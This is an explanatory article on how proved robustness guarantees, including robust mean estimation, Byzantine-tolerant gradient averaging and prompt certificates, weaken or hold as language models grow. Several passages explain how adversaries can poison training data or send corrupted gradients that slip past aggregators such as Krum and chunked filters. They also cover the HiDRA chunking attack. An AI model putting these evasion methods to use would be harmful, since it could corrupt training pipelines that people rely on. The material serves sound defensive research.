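# How robustness guarantees change as models grow to billions of parameters

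## What a robustness guarantee promises and which dimension it depends on

A robustness guarantee is a proved limit on the harm an adversary can do to a machine-learning system. The adversary might be someone who slips false examples into the training data, a hijacked computer that sends bad updates during training, or a user who rewords a prompt until the model misbehaves. A guarantee covers every attack of a stated kind, whereas testing covers only the attacks somebody thought to try. When researchers compute the limit for a particular model or input, they call it a certificate.

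Statisticians have worked on the problem since the 1960s, long before anyone used vectors with billions of entries. Many of the bounds contain a term that grows with dimension, so they could weaken as models get larger. Whether they do depends on what "dimension" refers to. In a language model, it can mean the parameter count, width, depth, vocabulary size or maximum prompt length. These grow at different rates, some of them hardly at all, and a given guarantee usually depends on only one or two of them.

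### Adversaries, threat models and norms

Every guarantee depends on a threat model, a statement of what the adversary may change and by how much. Let η be the corrupted fraction, the share of the n data points that the adversary controls. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (Diakonikolas and Kane, 2019) uses a severe threat model, in which the adversary inspects all n clean points and then replaces up to ηn of them with arbitrary points. In Huber's older model, the adversary can only add points and must choose them without seeing the clean ones. With 1,000 points and η = 0.01, either adversary controls about ten, but only the stronger one can choose them after seeing the rest. A proof against the stronger adversary therefore also covers the weaker one, but a proof against the weaker one need not cover the stronger.

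The finished guarantee is then roughly that, for every adversary the threat model allows, the error stays below a certain bound with high probability. This probability is over the random draw of the honest points, not over the adversary's behavior.

Some published certificates make that weaker kind of claim. *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models* (Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues, 2026) certifies language models against random typos and formatting changes, but not against someone who searches for the worst possible typo.

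"By how much" needs a measure of size, and two are common. The ℓ2 norm of a vector is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single coordinate, ignoring its sign. The ℓ2 norm can be up to √d times the ℓ∞ norm, where d is the number of coordinates, so the choice hardly matters in two or three dimensions but matters a lot in large models. An estimate that misses by 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates has an ℓ∞ error of 0.01 and an ℓ2 error of 0.64. With 8 billion coordinates, the same miss has an ℓ2 error of about 900. Restating a bound in the other norm can therefore introduce a factor of √d, even if the original bound didn't depend on d.

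### The numbers of one model

Qwen3-8B, an open-weight language model that Alibaba released in 2025, is a convenient example because the company has published the figures needed here. It is small compared with the frontier models of late 2026.

The model card from Qwen, Alibaba's model team, lists 8.2 billion parameters, the numbers that training sets. Anyone can reproduce this count from Qwen's published configuration file. Each layer has about 42 million parameters for attention, the step that moves information between tokens (words or pieces of words), and 151 million for the feed-forward step that follows. The 36 layers total 6.95 billion. Two tables that translate between tokens and vectors add 622 million each, bringing the total, N, to 8.19 billion.

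Training adjusts these parameters using gradients. A gradient lists, for each parameter, how fast the model's error on a batch of text would change if that parameter rose slightly. It has one entry per parameter, so d equals N for a gradient. At the precision of the released weights, one gradient would fill 16.4 GB, the same size as Qwen's download.

Activations, the vectors a network computes internally while it processes an input, are far shorter. In this model, each layer passes on one vector of 4,096 numbers (the model's width) for every token of the prompt.

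| Number | In Qwen3-8B | Guarantees that depend on it |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters (N) | 8.19 billion | Robust averaging of gradients |
| Training data | 36 trillion tokens | Certificates that count poisoned examples |
| Width | 4,096 | Detectors that watch activations |
| Layers | 36 | Bounds that multiply up the weights layer by layer |
| Vocabulary | 151,669 tokens | Certificates against changed words in a prompt |
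| Context length | 32,768 tokens, or 131,072 with an extension method | The same prompt certificates, and those that treat a prompt as one long vector |

The figure for training data comes from the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At that scale, an adversary with η of one in a million would control 36 million tokens.

Prompts are awkward because they can be described in two ways. A 1,000-token prompt can be treated as a string of vectors with about 4.1 million coordinates, or as a string of symbols with 1,000 positions. In the second case, the adversary's budget is the number of tokens it can replace. Replacing one token gives 152 million possible prompts, and replacing two gives more than ten quadrillion. These are too many to check one at a time, so certificates for prompts need a proof that covers them all together.

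Model dimensions grow at different rates within the same family. From Qwen3-0.6B to Qwen3-14B, the parameter count N rises more than twentyfold. The width rises only fivefold, from 1,024 to 5,120, according to *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026). The number of layers rises from 28 to 40, while the vocabulary and training data stay the same. A penalty proportional to √N therefore grows almost fivefold across these models, a penalty proportional to the square root of the width grows a little over twofold, and a penalty that depends on vocabulary size does not change. N itself can be ambiguous, because the largest Qwen3 model has 235 billion parameters but uses only 22 billion for each token.

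### Two facts about long vectors

Much of what follows relies on two geometric facts that seem odd to anyone used to three dimensions. Vershynin (2025) proves both in *High-Dimensional Probability*.

A random vector with d independent coordinates, each with mean zero and variance one, has a length close to √d, because its squared length is a sum of d terms that average one apiece. As long as the coordinates do not have unusually heavy tails, the typical gap between the length and √d does not grow with d. For normally distributed coordinates, the standard deviation of the length is about 0.7. At d = 4,096, nearly every such vector has a length between 62 and 66, and at d = 8.19 billion the lengths cluster just as tightly around 90,500.

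An adversary can shift a random 4,096-coordinate vector by 5 units in a fixed direction, which is five standard deviations along that direction, and barely change its length. The typical length rises from 64 to 64.2, well within the normal variation, so a filter that removes unusually long vectors won't remove it.

The other fact is that two directions chosen at random are nearly perpendicular when d is large. The cosine of the angle between them (1 for parallel, 0 for perpendicular) has a typical size of 1/√d, which is 0.58 in three dimensions and 0.016 in 4,096. A cosine of 0.016 puts the angle within about a degree of a right angle. In 4,096 dimensions, the chance that the cosine exceeds 0.1 is below three in a billion.

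When the dimension d is high, a deliberate attack therefore changes the output far more than random noise of the same length. Almost all of the noise lies in directions that don't affect the output, whereas an attacker can put the whole perturbation in the one direction that does, making its effect about √d times larger.

A correct bound on the effect of random input changes can still be looser than the worst case it was meant to improve on, as the certificate of Zhou and colleagues shows. It lets each of d input coordinates vary randomly by at most c, and assumes that the output has a Lipschitz constant γ, meaning that the output changes by at most γ per unit of change in the input. For m prompts and a permitted failure probability φ, the bound on the change in the output is C + cγ√(2d ln(2m/φ)), where C limits the average shift. With d = 4,096, m = 100 and φ = 5%, the second term is 261cγ.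 But if γ refers to the ℓ2 norm, as is usual, a change of at most c per coordinate has length at most 64c, so no change, random or malicious, can move the output by more than 64cγ. For a simple linear output, uniformly distributed random changes would typically move it by about 0.6cγ. Zhou and colleagues' second certificate uses the variance of the output instead of a Lipschitz constant, and d drops out of the formula, though the variance may itself depend on d.

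### Effective rank

Both geometric facts assume that a vector varies equally in all directions. Real data seldom does, so the nominal dimension d can badly overstate how many directions the data varies in substantially. The usual correction starts from the covariance matrix, which contains the variances and covariances of all the coordinates and determines how much the data varies along any direction. The effective rank is the trace of this matrix, which is the total variance, divided by its spectral norm, which is the variance in the most variable direction.

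If ten of 4,096 directions have variance 100 and the other 4,086 have variance 1, the total variance is 1,000 + 4,086 = 5,086. Dividing by the largest variance, 100, gives an effective rank of about 51. If all the variances were equal, the effective rank would be 4,096. If one direction had variance 10,000 and the rest had variance 1, it would be about 1.4, even though every direction still has some variation.

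Effective rank also affects the typical length of a vector. *Introduction to the non-asymptotic analysis of random matrices* (2010) shows that the mean squared length, after subtracting the average, is the effective rank times the spectral norm. Here that is 5,086, so a typical vector has length 71. The same paper shows that, for uncorrupted data without extremely long vectors, the number of points needed to estimate a covariance matrix grows in proportion to the effective rank times the logarithm of d. That product is about 420 in the example, compared with 34,000 when all directions vary equally. Statisticians call a bound "dimension-free" when only the spectral norm and the effective rank appear in it (*Sharper dimension-free bounds on the Frobenius distance*, 2023). Such a bound can still grow with the model if either quantity grows.

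However, the estimate is accurate only relative to the largest variance. In the example, a 10% error could be as large as 10, which is ten times the true variance in each of the 4,086 low-variance directions. An adversary who acts in one of those directions could go unnoticed.

The catch matters because language models often have a few dominant directions. In Llama-3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, one coordinate holds 32% of the variance of the activations at positions in the middle of a text, according to *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026). That alone caps the effective rank there at about 3. At the position where the model determines its answer, this coordinate no longer dominates, and the variation spreads over roughly 10 to 14 directions by a related measure. *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025) found a similar split between models. One or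 two directions account for 50–90% of the variance in the middle layers of Qwen2.5-1.5B and the GPT-2 models, while in Llama-3-8B it takes hundreds at every depth.

For Qwen3-8B, *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* reports an effective dimension of 2 at layer 14, against a width of 4,096. The effective dimension is 2 for all five models it lists, which range from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. It also reports that random pairs of Qwen3 activations have an average cosine of 0.99 or more in some layers, which means they are nearly parallel. A large offset shared by all the vectors can produce such cosines by itself, and subtracting the mean, as a covariance matrix does, removes it. Applying high-dimensional geometry to raw activations without subtracting the mean will give wrong answers.

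Here "effective rank" always means the ratio, because that is the quantity in the theorems. Published figures may use another definition. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) uses one based on entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. On a large sample from the worked example above, it would give about 3,960, while the ratio gives 51. Other ways of counting directions also give very different results. *A Single-Layer Model Can Do Language Modeling* (2026) describes the internal state of one small model, which is 2,496 numbers wide. It reports a stable rank (a close relative of effective rank) of 40 and a participation ratio (another soft count of directions) of 398, but capturing 90% of the variance takes 1,131 directions.

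### Where dimension enters

Whichever dimension d a guarantee depends on, it can affect the size of the error, the amount of data needed and the running time. Diakonikolas and Kane note that averaging corrupted data by taking the median of each coordinate separately can give an ℓ2 error of order η√d. They also describe a method that takes medians along a dense set of directions. It needs a number of points proportional to d, but its running time grows exponentially with d. To illustrate that growth, 2^d has 1,234 digits when d is 4,096.

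The meaning of the guaranteed quantity can also change while the formula stays the same. A certified radius is the size of the largest input change for which a prediction provably holds. If an adversary changes every coordinate equally, a radius of 1 in the ℓ2 norm allows a change of 1/64 to each coordinate of a 4,096-coordinate input, but only about 1/2,000 to each of the 4.1 million coordinates of a 1,000-token prompt.

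## Estimating an average from partly corrupted data

Robust statistics grew out of the problem of estimating an average when an adversary controls part of the data. In machine learning, the data points are often very long vectors, such as the gradients that a training run averages at every step. The median does about as well as any method can when each point is a single number, but its obvious extension to points with a billion coordinates can be off by 400 standard deviations. Nobody had a fast method that avoided this until 2016.

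### What the adversary may do

Huber's model draws every data point from the mixture (1 − η)P + ηQ, where P is the clean distribution whose mean the statistician wants to estimate and Q is any distribution the adversary chooses. The stronger, adaptive adversary replaces points after seeing them all, so it can delete honest points as well as add false ones. Deletion alone can bias the estimate. Removing the top 1% of a large sample from a normal distribution with unit variance lowers the mean by 0.027 and leaves no outlier to find.

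More data cannot drive the error to zero in either model. Suppose η = 0.01 and two normal distributions with unit variance have means 0.0253 apart. They overlap so much that the adversary can make the resulting mixtures identical by adding 1% false points to each. An estimator that sees only the mixture must then misestimate the mean by at least 0.0127 in one case. Diakonikolas and Kane use this argument to show that an error of order η is unavoidable in every dimension.

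### Why the coordinate-wise median fails

The coordinate-wise median takes the median of each coordinate separately over all the points. Suppose the clean points have independent, normally distributed coordinates with unit variance, and the adversary adds 1% of points with enormous values in every coordinate. Half of all the points lie below the median, and all of those are clean. So 0.5/0.99, or 50.5%, of the clean points lie below the median, which puts it 0.0127 above the true mean. This error is 1.27η, the same as the unavoidable error from the previous paragraph, so no estimator beats the median in one dimension.

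An error of 0.0127 in each of d coordinates gives an ℓ2 error of 0.0127√d. For d = 10^9, that is about 400, whereas the best estimators have an error of order 0.02. The strong adversary can push the error only slightly above 400. It could nearly double the shift in one coordinate by deleting points on the low side, but almost every honest point is on the low side in about half of the coordinates and on the high side in the rest, where deleting it would reduce the shift.

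The coordinate-wise median still works when each coordinate is used separately, since its ℓ∞ error stays at 0.0127. It fails when errors combine across coordinates, as they do when the vector gives the direction of a model update.

Other simple remedies can also have errors that grow in proportion to √d. Discarding points unusually far from the center and averaging the rest can fail because the uncorrupted points all lie about √d from the mean, or 31,600 here. The adversary can put its 1% at that same distance, all in one direction, and move the average by 316. The geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the data points, can also have an error of order η√d.

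### The Tukey median

The ordinary median works well along any single direction. In 1975, John Tukey generalized it to use all directions at once. The depth of a location is the smallest share of the data on one side of any flat cut through it, and the Tukey median is the deepest location.

We can see why its error has no dimension factor by taking Huber's model with η = 0.01 and plenty of data. Any cut through the true mean leaves half of the honest points, or 49.5% of all points, on each side. The true mean therefore has a depth of at least 49.5%, and the deepest location is at least as deep. A cut through the deepest location, perpendicular to the line joining it to the true mean, must then have at least 49.5% of all points on the side away from the true mean. Even if every false point is on that side, the honest points there make up at least 48.5% of the total, or 49% of the honest data.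 For a normal distribution, this means the cut, and so the deepest location, is at most 0.025 from the true mean, whether d is one or a billion.

The Tukey median is NP-hard to compute, so no known algorithm can find it in every case in time polynomial in n and d. Exact methods take time exponential in d, and according to Diakonikolas and Kane, the proposed approximations get worse as the dimension rises. For decades, statisticians had to choose between an accurate estimator and a fast one.

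### The filter algorithm

Two groups independently solved this problem in 2016. Lai, Rao and Vempala found a fast method whose error grows only with the square root of log d. Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Estimators in High Dimensions without the Computational Intractability*, removed the error's dependence on d. The simpler of their two algorithms, the filter, works as follows for normally distributed data with unit variance in every direction.

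1. Compute the mean and the covariance matrix of the points, and find the direction in which they vary most.
2. Compare the variance in that direction with the most that clean data would allow, which is 1 plus a constant times η log(1/η). If it is within the limit, return the mean and stop.
3. Otherwise, measure how far each point lies from the center along that direction. Find a cutoff beyond which there are many more points than a normal distribution would put there, and delete everything beyond it.
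4. Go back to the first step with the points that remain.

The method works because outliers cannot move the mean far without inflating the variance. Suppose 1% of the data points are false and they shift the mean by 1 in some direction. They must lie an average of 100 units out in that direction, since 0.01 × 100 = 1. Variance is an average of squared distances, so they add about 0.01 × 100² = 100 to a variance that should be 1. They add even more if their distances vary, because the average of the squares is never less than the square of the average. In general, if a fraction η of the points is false, shifting the mean by s adds about s²/η to the variance.

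The attack that moved the average by 316 adds ten million to the variance in one direction. The filter detects it on the first pass, although no test based on length can.

The adversary can still hide a small shift in the mean. It can delete the most extreme 1% of the honest points along its chosen direction, which lowers the variance there by about 0.075. It can then add false points that bring the variance back to its expected value, which shifts the mean by √(0.01 × 0.075), or about 0.027. The most extreme fraction η of a normal distribution contributes variance of order η log(1/η), which is the source of the logarithm in both the limit in step 2 and the final error.

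The filter deletes some genuine points. In the version that Diakonikolas and Kane analyze, fewer than a third of the points removed in each round are genuine, so the data get cleaner every time. The filter also leaves some false points in place. If the adversary scatters them in random directions, they may be impossible to tell from genuine ones, but their effects on the average mostly cancel out.

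Diakonikolas and Kane state the stopping rule as a lemma. If no direction has a variance above 1 + λ, the sample mean is off by at most a constant times η√log(1/η) + √(ηλ). Anyone can compute λ from the corrupted data, so this bound is a certificate. However, it assumes that the honest points came from a distribution with the stated variance and tails, which no one can verify from the corrupted data.

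Because the filter searches one direction at a time, it may also delete many uncorrupted points. *Robust Mean Estimation in High Dimensions* (Deshmukh, Liu and Veeravalli, 2021) gives an example with two separate clusters of outliers. The paper's method instead searches for the smallest set of points whose removal brings the variance down to an acceptable level. Unlike the filter, it doesn't require η in advance, and it tolerates corrupted fractions up to about 0.29.

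### Error rates

The best achievable accuracy depends on what the statistician knows about the clean data. If the statistician knows only that the variance is at most 1 in every direction, the clean distribution might put 1% of its points 10 units from the rest. Those points would account for almost all of the variance (0.01 × 10² = 1) and shift the mean by 0.1. An adversary could delete them, or add such points to data that had none, and no test could detect the change. The unavoidable error is therefore of order √η, where η is the corrupted fraction of the data.

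Because the filter has no known tail to compare the data against, it also needs a different deletion step. It removes points at random, with a probability that rises with the squared distance along the suspicious direction. On average, this removes at least as many corrupted points as uncorrupted ones.

The table gives the rates from Diakonikolas and Kane's survey, leaving out constants and, in the last column, logarithms.

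| Known about the clean data | Error of fast methods | Error at η = 0.01 | Points needed | Points needed at d = 10^9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tails like a normal distribution, covariance known | η√log(1/η) | 0.02 | d/η² | 10^13 |
| Bounded fourth moments, unit variance in every direction | η^(3/4) | 0.03 | d/η^(3/2) | 10^12 |
| Variance at most 1 in every direction | √η | 0.1 | d/η | 10^11 |

The first row requires a known covariance because the statistician must rescale the data to unit variance in every direction before running the filter. Judging by the rest of the table, this requirement is hard to meet when d is large.

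### What "dimension-free" leaves out

The amount of data required depends on d, although the errors in the table do not. The example needs 10^13 points with a billion coordinates each, which would fill 20 billion terabytes at two bytes per number.

Even when nobody tampers with the data, the plain average of n points is off by about √(d/n), so reaching an error of η takes about d/η² points. With a million points and d = 10^9, sampling error alone is about 32. A robust method cannot remove that error, and the extra 0.02 from corruption is negligible by comparison.

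Peng and Neykov (2026), in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point*, separate the two sources of error exactly, up to constant factors. For normal data with unit variance and any η below one half, the best achievable mean squared error is the larger of two terms:

- d/(n(1 − 2η)), from sampling
- η² log(e/(1 − 2η)), from corruption

Only the sampling term depends on the dimension d. In that term, n(1 − 2η) is the number of clean points minus the number of corrupted ones, as if each corrupted point cancelled a clean one. This reduces the effective sample size by 2% at η = 0.01 and by 98% at η = 0.49. Even at η = 0.49, the corruption term adds an error of only about 1.1 in any dimension. The theorem describes what is statistically possible and sets no limit on computing time.

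Peng and Neykov also show that estimating the mean can take less data when the mean is sparse. If at most s of its coordinates are nonzero, s log(ed/s) replaces d in the sampling term. With s = 1,000 and d = 10^9, s log(ed/s) is about 15,000.

The table also omits the scale of the data. The √η in its last row stands for √(η‖Σ‖), where ‖Σ‖ is the spectral norm of the covariance matrix. This norm can grow with d. Suppose each of a billion coordinates has unit variance and every pair has a correlation of 0.01. The correlations add up along the direction in which all the coordinates rise together, so the variance there is about ten million. At η = 0.01, the "dimension-free" error is then of order √(0.01 × 10^7), or 316, which is close to the coordinate-wise median's 400.

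### Effective rank in place of dimension

The same example needs far less data than you would expect from the table. Its total variance is 10^9 and its spectral norm is 10^7, so its effective rank is about 100. Sampling error falls to 316, the level of the corruption error, after only 10,000 points, partly because 316 is such a loose target.

Oliveira, Rico and Thompson (2026), in *The optimization landscape of robust high-dimensional mean estimation*, prove a bound of this kind for the strong adversary. With a permitted failure probability φ, the error is at most a constant times

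√(tr(Σ)/n) + √(‖Σ‖ log(3/φ)/n) + ν_p η^(1 − 1/p).

Here tr(Σ) is the total variance, which equals the effective rank times the spectral norm, and d does not appear separately in the bound. ν_p measures how heavy the tails are. It is the p-th root of the average p-th power of the deviation from the mean, taken in the direction where this is largest. The bound holds for every p ≥ 2 for which ν_p is finite, so the user can choose the p that makes it smallest.

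The algorithms give each point a weight and gradually lower the weights of suspicious points instead of deleting them. Each step computes the direction of largest variance once. At d = 10^9, the full covariance matrix would have 10^18 entries, but the power method can approximate this direction without storing the matrix, by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the data. The user doesn't need to know p or ν_p.

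The algorithms reach the bound only when the covariance is known or the variance is equal in all directions. For a general unknown covariance, the error gains an extra term of order √(η‖Σ‖), so light tails no longer help much. The proof also requires the trimmed fraction, which slightly exceeds η, to stay below one third. Oliveira and colleagues found the same threshold in simulations of all four algorithms they tested.

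### What fast algorithms cannot reach

Some of these gaps between possible and practical accuracy may be permanent. The main evidence concerns statistical-query algorithms, which can use only approximate averages of functions over the data, such as the variance in a given direction, and never individual data points. Despite this restriction, the class includes versions of most standard methods, such as the filter.

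Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart (2016) prove in *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* that no polynomial-time statistical query algorithm can substantially improve on the filter's error of η√log(1/η) against the strong adversary, so none can match the Tukey median's error of order η. In Huber's model, where the adversary cannot delete points, a more elaborate filter does reach order η in polynomial time. The difference matters little in practice, since √log(1/η) is only 2.1 at η = 0.01 and 3.7 at η = 10⁻⁶.

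The gaps in data requirements are much larger. With unlimited computing time, a number of points proportional to d is enough to estimate a covariance matrix to within 10% in spectral norm when a small fraction of the data is corrupted. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that fast statistical-query algorithms need about d² points. At d = 10^9, that means roughly 10^18 points instead of 10^9. Robustness causes this gap, because on clean data the sample covariance is fast to compute and accurate with a number of points proportional to d. Diakonikolas and colleagues find a similar gap for means with only s nonzero coordinates, where fast robust algorithms need a number of points that grows with s² instead of s.

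The covariance result matters for averages too, because the filter's best error rate assumes a known covariance. Oliveira and colleagues point out that when the covariance is unknown, the lower bounds suggest no fast statistical-query algorithm can improve on the error rate √(η‖Σ‖) with substantially fewer than d² points, even when the tails are light.

More data makes smaller errors possible. *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026) covers a broad family of distributions that includes the normal, with unknown covariance. For an even number m, it gives an error of order mη^(1 − 1/m), measured relative to the spread of the data in each direction. The time and data needed are polynomial in d for any fixed m. Reaching an error of η log(1/η) requires m to grow as η shrinks, and the time and data needed then become quasi-polynomial, meaning that the exponent itself grows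 slowly. For vectors with a billion coordinates, collecting even d² points is infeasible, so the result describes what is possible in principle in polynomial time.

Very small values of the corrupted fraction η are easier to handle. When η is far below 1/√d, the method in *A fast and slightly robust covariance estimator* (2025) needs only about d points, up to logarithms. The best earlier polynomial-time methods the paper cites needed about ηd². With d = 10^9 and one corrupted point in a million, that is a drop from 10^12 points to roughly 10^9. But 1/√d is only 0.00003 at this size, and it shrinks as d grows, so the tolerance for corruption does depend on dimension here.

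### Experiments

In 1997, Huber complained that the provably robust methods of the day seemed unable to cope with even "a 2000 by 50 matrix or so". Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues ran the filter on larger datasets using a laptop with 8 GB of memory, in experiments first presented in 2017 and reported in *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2018). They corrupted 10% of the data, varied the dimension d from 100 to 400, and used 1,000 points per dimension. The errors of the plain average, the geometric median and simple pruning all grew with d. The filter's error was almost the same as that of averaging only the uncorrupted points.

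A direct implementation of the 2016 algorithm often removed no outliers because its thresholds were too cautious. To make it work, the team adjusted the thresholds until the filter discarded roughly the expected fraction of points.

Plotting the two main directions of variation in genetic data from 1,387 Europeans produces a rough map of Europe. In one test, adding false points destroyed this map, and the filter mostly restored it. But the filter also deleted data from some real people, particularly those from Eastern Europe and Turkey. A small group of genuine points that differs from the rest can look just like an attack, and Turkey had only four people in the data.

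These experiments had far more points than dimensions, but with large models the opposite is usually true. In *Robust High-Dimensional Mean Estimation With Low Data Size, an Empirical Study*, Anderson and Phillips (2025) examined cases with about as many points as dimensions, or fewer. A common implementation of the filter flags any variance above 1 + 3η log(1/η), which is 1.69 at η = 0.1. But when there are as many points as dimensions, clean normal data have a variance of about 4 in their most variable direction by chance, so the filter would start deleting honest points even without an attack. By the same calculation, clean data pass the test only when there are at least 11 points per dimension.

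Anderson and Phillips fix this by adding a term in √(d/n) to the threshold. Several robust methods then came close to the average of the honest points, even with very little data. The most consistent was a variant of the filter that scores each point along many directions at once. The modified methods could also improve substantially on the plain average for embeddings from language and image models, although those data are not normally distributed. When data are scarce, however, matching the honest average still leaves a large error. With unit variance and n = d, that average is off by about 1, almost fifty times the 0.02 guaranteed at η = 0.01 with unlimited data.

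## Robust averaging of gradients during training

Training a model requires estimating an average gradient thousands of times. At each step, many computers calculate gradients from different examples, and a server averages them to decide how to change the parameters. A robust aggregator replaces this average with a rule that limits the influence of corrupted gradients. A gradient has one entry per parameter, so the dimension d in every bound is the parameter count, N.

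The number of gradients, n, is far smaller. In federated learning, where phones or hospitals train a shared model without handing over their data, one step might average the gradients of 100 participants, called workers. Researchers call a worker Byzantine if it may send any vector. *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017) proved that no fixed weighted average tolerates even one Byzantine worker, because whatever its weight, that worker can send a vector large enough to move the result anywhere.

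An attacker who can only tamper with training examples has less freedom than a Byzantine worker, because the gradients must still be computed from some set of examples. A guarantee against Byzantine workers therefore also covers data poisoning.

### Krum, trimmed mean and geometric median

The trimmed mean, which Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) studied in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, discards a fixed share of the largest and smallest values in each coordinate and averages the rest. Like the coordinate-wise median and the geometric median, it can have an error that grows with √d, where d is the number of parameters.

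Blanchard and colleagues proposed Krum, a rule that selects one gradient. If f of the n workers may be Byzantine, the server scores each gradient by its average squared distance to the n − f gradients nearest to it, counting itself, and uses the one with the lowest score. A variant called MultiKrum averages the m gradients with the lowest scores.

Distances between gradients are a poor way to detect malicious ones in high dimensions. If honest gradients vary independently in each of d coordinates with standard deviation σ, two of them are typically σ√(2d) apart. Shifting one coordinate of one gradient by σ√d increases that distance by only about 22%. With a billion parameters, that shift is about 31,600 standard deviations. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018), in *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, showed that distance-based rules let an attacker shift a coordinate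 by an amount of order √d. Existing proofs did not rule this out because they guaranteed only that training would converge, and a large network's training can converge to many different points, including useless ones.

Bulyan uses Krum repeatedly to select a set of gradients, then averages the values nearest the median in each coordinate. This prevents a huge shift in any one coordinate, though small shifts in all of them can still add up. Bulyan needs at least 4f + 3 workers to tolerate f Byzantine ones, so fewer than a quarter of the workers can be Byzantine.

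Even Krum's convergence proof has a condition that involves d. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) restates it as requiring the true gradient to be longer than σ√d, the typical length of the noise in one worker's gradient, times a constant that depends on n and f. For 100 workers and f = 8, the constant in *Combining Differential Privacy and Byzantine Resilience in Distributed SGD* (2021) means the true gradient must be more than 18 times as long as that noise. The condition gets harder to meet as training approaches a minimum, where the true gradient shrinks toward zero.

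### MultiKrum and the choice of yardstick

Practitioners have long preferred MultiKrum to Krum, but nobody had proved that it was robust until Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) did so in *Byzantine Machine Learning*. They define a robustness coefficient, κ*, as the largest possible value of this ratio:

squared distance between the rule's output and the honest average ÷ average squared distance between the honest gradients and their own average.

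For 100 workers and f = 8, the bounds put κ* between 1.1 and 6.4 for Krum, and between 0.4 and 2.3 for MultiKrum with m = 92. These bounds don't depend explicitly on the dimension d, but the denominator of κ* is the total variance, which is the sum of the variances of all coordinates. With unit variance in each of 2^30 coordinates (about a billion), MultiKrum's upper bound still allows an error of about 50,000.

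If we know only the total variance of the honest gradients, no rule can avoid this dependence. Bareilles and colleagues show that κ* is at least f/(n − 2f) for every aggregator. Farhadkhani, Guerraoui and colleagues (2024) reach a similar conclusion about the trained model in *On the Relevance of Byzantine Robust Optimization Against Data Poisoning*. When workers hold different kinds of data, the final loss exceeds the minimum by an amount of order (f/n)(ζ²/μ), where ζ² measures how much the honest workers' gradients differ and μ describes the shape of the loss. No gradient-based method of the usual kind can beat this order of error, even if the bad workers follow the protocol and only their data are false. Trimmed mean with momentum (a running average of each worker's past gradients) achieves it even against Byzantine workers.

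That theorem assumes training can stop only at a minimum of the loss, which rules out the useless stopping points that worried El Mhamdi and colleagues. The quantity ζ² is a squared distance summed over all coordinates, so it too can grow with the model.

The trimmed mean is optimal even though it is a weak aggregator, because all the variation might lie in one direction. The total variance then equals the largest variance, and a strong aggregator has no advantage. If the variation is spread out, a weak aggregator's error can exceed a strong one's by a factor of up to about the square root of the effective rank. This factor is √d only when all directions vary equally.

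Having few gradients limits the gap further. A set of 100 gradients can differ from its average in at most 99 directions, however many coordinates the gradients have, so its effective rank is at most 99 and the factor is at most about 10. The gap narrows because the strong bound gets worse. With n = 100 gradients and d = 2^30 coordinates of unit variance, chance alone produces a direction with a variance of about d/n, or 11 million. *Quantum Entropy Scoring for Fast Robust Mean Estimation and Improved Outlier Detection* (Dong, Hopkins and Li, 2019) includes this sampling error as a separate term, √(d/n), in its error bound.

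### What strong aggregation costs

Strong aggregators such as the filter have to find directions in which the gradients vary too much. The textbook method builds and decomposes the d × d covariance matrix, which takes about d³ operations. At d = 2^30, that is about 1.2 × 10^27 operations. A computer doing 10^18 operations a second would need about 40 years for one decomposition, and the filter may need hundreds in a single training step. One pass over 1,000 gradients takes about 10^12 operations, or a microsecond on the same computer.

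The table combines figures from Blanchard and colleagues, Diakonikolas and Kane, Dong and colleagues, and *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions* (Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, 2023). Errors are in units of the standard deviation in the most variable direction. They are calculated assuming equal variance in all directions and leave out constants, logarithmic factors and sampling error. The last column uses n = 1,000, d = 2^30 and η = 0.2.

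| Aggregator | Error | Running time | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean, coordinate-wise median | √(ηd) | nd | 10^12 |
| Geometric median | √(ηd) | nd | 10^12 |
| Krum | √d | n²d | 10^15 |
| Filter, exact decomposition | √η | ηnd³ | 10^29 |
| Filter, approximate top direction | √η | nd² | 10^21 |
| Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge's method | √η | nd/η⁶ | 10^16 |
| Dong and colleagues' method | √η | nd | 10^12 |
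| Tukey median | √η | exponential in d | out of reach |

Krum's error has no η because it returns one worker's gradient, noise included, and so is off by about √d even without an attack.

*High-Dimensional Robust Mean Estimation in Nearly-Linear Time* (Cheng, Diakonikolas and Ge, 2018) gave the first method with a dimension-free error and a running time close to nd, but only for a constant η. The running time includes a factor of 1/η⁶, which is a trillion at η = 0.01. Dong and colleagues removed this factor. Their method also scores each point along all the high-variance directions at once, whereas the filter may need up to d rounds if the adversary spreads its points over many perpendicular directions. They tested the scores only for detecting outliers, on data with up to 8,192 dimensions.

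### Chunking and the HiDRA attack

People made the filter practical to run by splitting each gradient into chunks. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning with Optimal Statistical Rates and Privacy Guarantees* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) provided the standard implementation, which uses chunks of 1,000 coordinates, runs the filter on each chunk separately and joins the results. At d = 2^30, this reduces one round of decompositions from about 10^27 operations to about 10^15.

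Chunking makes the error grow as √d again, because the adversary can cause an error of order √η in every chunk. Errors in different chunks are perpendicular, so their squares add, and d/m chunks of length m give a total error of order √(ηd/m). Chunks of length 1 would give the trimmed mean's error, and a single chunk of length d would give the filter's. With m = 1,000, the error is about 32 times smaller than the trimmed mean's but grows just as fast with d. At d = 2^30 there are about a million chunks, so the total error is about 1,000 times the error in one.

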